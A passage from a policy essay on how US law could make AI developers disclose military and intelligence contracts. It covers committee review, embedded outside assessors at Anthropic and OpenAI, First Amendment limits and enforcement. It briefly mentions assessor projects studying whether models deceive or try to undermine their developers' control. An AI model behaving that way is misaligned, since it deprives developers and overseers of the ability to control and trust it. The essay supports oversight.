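A developer could also send its complete contracts, including amendments and prices, to a congressional committee or a regulator with cleared staff. It would describe how the military version of its model differs from the commercial one. The committee would read all three of the hypothetical developer's contracts but would still have to ask the reseller or the agency who the final customer was.

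Only this design would give anyone outside the executive branch most of the six facts about each contract. But the public would learn almost nothing directly, and committee members, like Senator Wyden, could be unable to correct a public statement they knew was false.

The committee could reduce that risk by publishing a short yearly statement on how many contracts it had read, how many developers had failed to report, and whether any developer's public description of its limits was wrong. If the law required the statement, members would not have to persuade the Pentagon each year that publishing it was safe.

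A collection of every developer's contracts would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. The committee would have to keep it on classified systems and let few people read it. Its staff would need enough technical knowledge to understand the contracts.

### Outside assessors

An assessor can read evidence withheld from the public and publish a conclusion about it. AI companies began trying a version of this for safety research in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team.

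Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, but critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government oversight.

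METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of an outside report that withholds confidential evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

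Readers therefore knew METR's conclusion and roughly how much of the support for it was missing. They couldn't check the reasoning, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a case like that, the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, so it matters who chooses the assessor.

OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people on whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

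| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about the gaps | Whether the redactions were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

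Some safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and couldn't read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

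These agreements concern the behaviour of models and the pace of research, and none of them covers classified work. Some of their terms would work badly in a law on defence contracts. Anthropic can have customer data removed, and almost everything about how the Pentagon uses Claude is arguably customer data. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and the same rule for government-only models would block publication of results on models the public can't test.

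Apollo's rule about staff would also be hard to apply to classified projects. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. On a classified project, the Pentagon would probably have to confirm the information instead, and it might classify its refusal too.

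A cleared assessor would also be less independent than METR, because the government grants clearances and reviews what clearance holders want to publish. Congress could reduce this problem by letting one of its committees, or its auditors at GAO, appoint and pay the assessor. The committee should also receive the full findings. OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, in which an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's unredacted report.

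The assessor's public conclusion could be very short. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims made by developers. For a defence contract, the claim might be "our published limits apply to this customer", and the assessor would answer "true", "false" or "impossible to determine". If the hypothetical developer's network contract had a classified clause that let the Pentagon suspend the developer's limits on surveillance, the assessor would answer "false". Employees would learn that they shouldn't rely on the published limits, without the answer revealing to a foreign intelligence service who was under surveillance.

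If even that revealed too much, the assessor could report on several developers together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. An assessor of the eight classified-network agreements could report, for example, that two of them let the Pentagon suspend their limits, without saying which two. That would be more useful to Congress than to an employee of one of the eight companies.

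### What each audience would learn

The table shows what more each group would learn from the hypothetical developer's disclosures under each design, if legislators adopted that design alone. A foreign intelligence service could read everything in the first three columns.

| Design | Investors | Users and staff | People affected abroad | Committee or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | The work brings in $215 million, 4.3% of revenue | The same, but not what the work is | Almost nothing | The same as investors |
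| Range | The work provides 2% to 5% of revenue | The same, but not what the work is | Almost nothing | The same as investors |
| Delayed list | The developer reaches an intelligence agency through a reseller | The same, perhaps a year late | An unnamed US intelligence agency uses the model | The list before publication, and the reasons for any longer delay |
| Limits on use | Which promises could cause a dispute | What the limits say and whether they bind the reseller's customer | Whether any of the limits protect foreigners | The same as users and staff |
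| Confidential reports | Nothing, unless the committee issues a statement | The same as investors | The same as investors | All three contracts in full, but the agency's name only if the reseller or agency supplies it |
| Cleared assessor | Whether the developer's public claims are accurate | The same as investors | The same as investors, if the claims concern foreigners | The assessor's full findings |

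Investors get most of what they need from a range, but users and staff learn very little from it. Published limits are more useful to users and staff than the other designs, particularly if an assessor checks that no secret clause contradicts those limits. A family abroad would not learn from any of these designs whether an army had used the model against them.

### Can the law make a company say it?

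Twitter sued because the government would not let it disclose as much as it wanted. Companies can also sue over disclosure requirements, since the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship.

American courts are fairly lenient about rules that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, such a rule must be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and must not be unduly burdensome. If this test doesn't apply, the government has to justify the rule much more thoroughly.

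The SEC's conflict minerals rule required some companies to state, in their reports to the SEC and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement by two votes to one but left the rest of the rule in place. The majority held that the lenient test applied only to advertising and product labels. It added that the requirement would have failed even under that test, because the government had not shown that the statement would reduce the fighting in Congo and because the phrase was controversial. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the court had said that the phrase made companies tell consumers their products were "ethically tainted".

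A law on military AI should therefore require companies to disclose facts, such as "We earned between $100 million and $250 million from defence and intelligence customers", and leave the moral judgement to readers. Requiring a company to state that a model "has not been found free of involvement in unlawful killing" would repeat the SEC's mistake.

Developers could still argue that any statement about military AI is controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California notice about state-funded abortions, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take a position on a disputed question. Requiring developers to state on a form whether their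 model was part of a "weapon" might fail for the same reason. But in 2020 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that made hospitals publish the prices they had privately negotiated with insurers, and that ruling would help defend a requirement to publish contract terms.

The law's stated purpose also matters. If Congress said the law was meant to reduce the military use of AI, it would have to argue that disclosure has that effect, and the evidence from other industries is weak. Congress could more easily show that disclosure informs investors, employees and voters.

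Congress could avoid much of the constitutional risk by putting the disclosure duty in the Pentagon's contracts. The government can generally attach conditions to the work it pays for, though the Supreme Court held in 2013 that it can't use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A clause requiring a developer to publish the terms of that same contract should be allowed under that ruling. If the Pentagon publishes its own figures, or an assessor publishes a conclusion, the company isn't being forced to speak.

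### Evasion, small firms and foreign rivals

A developer could avoid a badly written law by selling through resellers. The hypothetical developer could move its office and network contracts to the same reseller and report one commercial customer. To prevent this, the law would have to count final users. Each reseller would tell the developer what kind of agency it was supplying, or tell the regulator directly if the agency's name was secret. The law should also add up each customer's orders over the year, so that a developer couldn't split a large contract into pieces that each fell below the reporting threshold.

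The duty would cost small firms a larger share of their income. If lawyers and record-keeping cost $200,000 a year, the hypothetical developer would spend about 0.1% of its defence and intelligence revenue on them, while a start-up with $2 million of such revenue would spend 10%. A range also protects a small firm less, because the firm may have only one contract and one product.

Firms below some revenue threshold could be exempted from public disclosure but still have to send the regulator a copy of each contract, which would take little work because they already have the document. This would be better than exempting them entirely, because a small firm may sell a specialised surveillance tool that deserves more scrutiny than a large developer's chatbot.

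The argument about foreign rivals is partly right. Chinese developers have no comparable duty to disclose, so China's intelligence services could read American disclosures while American citizens learned nothing about any work DeepSeek does for the Chinese military. This is a reason to leave operational details out of public reports, as most of these designs already do. But it doesn't follow that American developers would lose the Pentagon's business, because a duty written into its contracts would also bind their competitors for those contracts.

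American developers could lose sales to other governments, because a defence ministry that wanted secrecy might choose a French or Israeli supplier over an American one that had to name it as a customer. The worry is reasonable, since oil companies subject to the European payment disclosure rules won fewer licences in Africa. Legislators could ask for confidential reports on sales to foreign governments and publish only a range for the combined total, though people in those countries would then learn less.

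### Who would enforce the duty

The SEC has experience policing disclosure, but its authority over private developers is narrow, and its staff don't normally read classified contracts. The bills before Congress would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which could cover private companies too. But the regulator would be part of the executive branch, like the Pentagon, so a president who wanted secrecy could tell it not to investigate.

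Pentagon contracting officers could withhold payment from a developer that failed to report, but they would have little reason to do so when their own department preferred not to disclose the work. GAO answers to Congress and can examine many federal contractors' records, so it is better placed to compare what developers and the Pentagon report. But it can't fine anyone, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

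Employees might be the most effective enforcers. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue a federal contractor on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of any money recovered. If each invoice certified that the developer had made its required disclosures, an engineer who knew the certification was false could sue. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If the Pentagon knew about the missing disclosures and kept paying, the developer would argue that they were not material, and it might well win. Congress could solve this problem by setting a fixed penalty for each missing report, whether or not the Pentagon objected.
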